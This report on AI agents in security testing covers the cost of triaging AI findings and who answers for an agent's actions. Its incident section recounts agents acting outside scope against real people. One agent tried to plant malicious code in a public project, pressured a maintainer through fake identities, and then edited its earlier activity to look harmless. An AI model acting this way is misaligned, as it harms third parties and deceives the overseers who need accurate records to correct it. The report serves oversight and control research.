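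A reviewer with only two weeks could start with the most serious findings, but that works only if the severity ratings are reliable. If a model rates nine out of ten findings as high or critical, its ratings barely help the reviewer choose where to start.

In AISI's cloud trial, the source code review took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports rated high or critical. Yet it used the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered. Some reports described design choices AISI had made deliberately, and others described weaknesses that another part of the system already prevented.

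Automatic checks can reduce this work. In Mozilla's system, the model writes and runs a test to trigger each suspected bug, which removes many false findings before a person sees them. Cloudflare recommends using one model to find flaws and a different one to check them. These checks may also discard real flaws, and nobody will know unless a person examines a sample of the rejected findings.

Cost figures that leave out the reviewer's time can greatly understate the cost of a finding. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), agents running Claude Opus models attacked a practice network for $2.68 to $3.63 in model fees per confirmed finding. At the paper's estimated rate of $150 an hour for a junior tester, half an hour spent checking a finding would cost $75, more than 20 times the model fee. The paper also warns that its deliberately vulnerable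 network makes the agents look better than they would on a company's working systems.

Many organisations aren't ready for this amount of checking. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey of 158 security practitioners by the vendor Pentest-Tools.com, found that only about one in five had a process for sorting large numbers of AI findings. Firms told the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, that even after experts reject a large share of the output, the remaining flaws can overload the staff who fix them. In such a firm, an operator who sends fewer but better findings could improve security more than one who finds extra flaws.

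### Who answers for the agent?

The client gives permission to attack particular systems, and someone at the testing firm is responsible for anything the agent does outside them. This is a reason to have a human operator even if the operator never finds a flaw or improves the solve rate.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes what can happen without close supervision. In July 2026 the institute ran agents 122 times on simulated networks, with internet access and with the developers' safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world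 harm.

These conditions were unusual. Some agents had faulty instructions that implied the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told them not to use the internet to deceive people. But some agents went outside the task even when they had correct instructions. AISI also acknowledges that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

An operator reading the log as the agent worked would probably have recognised the attack. The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only on the morning of 28 July. Once staff looked at the agent's activity, they quickly found the malicious code and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

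An operator on duty wouldn't guarantee a faster response, especially if they supervised many agents at once. An operator who checked only the public record could also have missed what was happening, because when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Requiring approval before an agent contacts any system outside the agreed list would give the operator fewer decisions and more time for each.

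Technical limits can work without anyone paying attention. AISI is now restricting internet access in these tests and adding monitoring that can block forbidden actions as they happen. Sophos combined network restrictions with human approval, and its agent stayed within bounds. But one test without a violation is weak evidence of safety. If agents broke the rules in 8 per cent of tests, as they did in AISI's runs, a single test would show no violation 92 per cent of the time.

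None of these trials measured how often operators stop a forbidden action in time. Researchers could test this in a sandbox by adding harmless but out-of-scope proposals to an agent's requests and counting how many the operators reject. They could also vary the number of agents each operator supervises to see when operators start missing the out-of-scope proposals.
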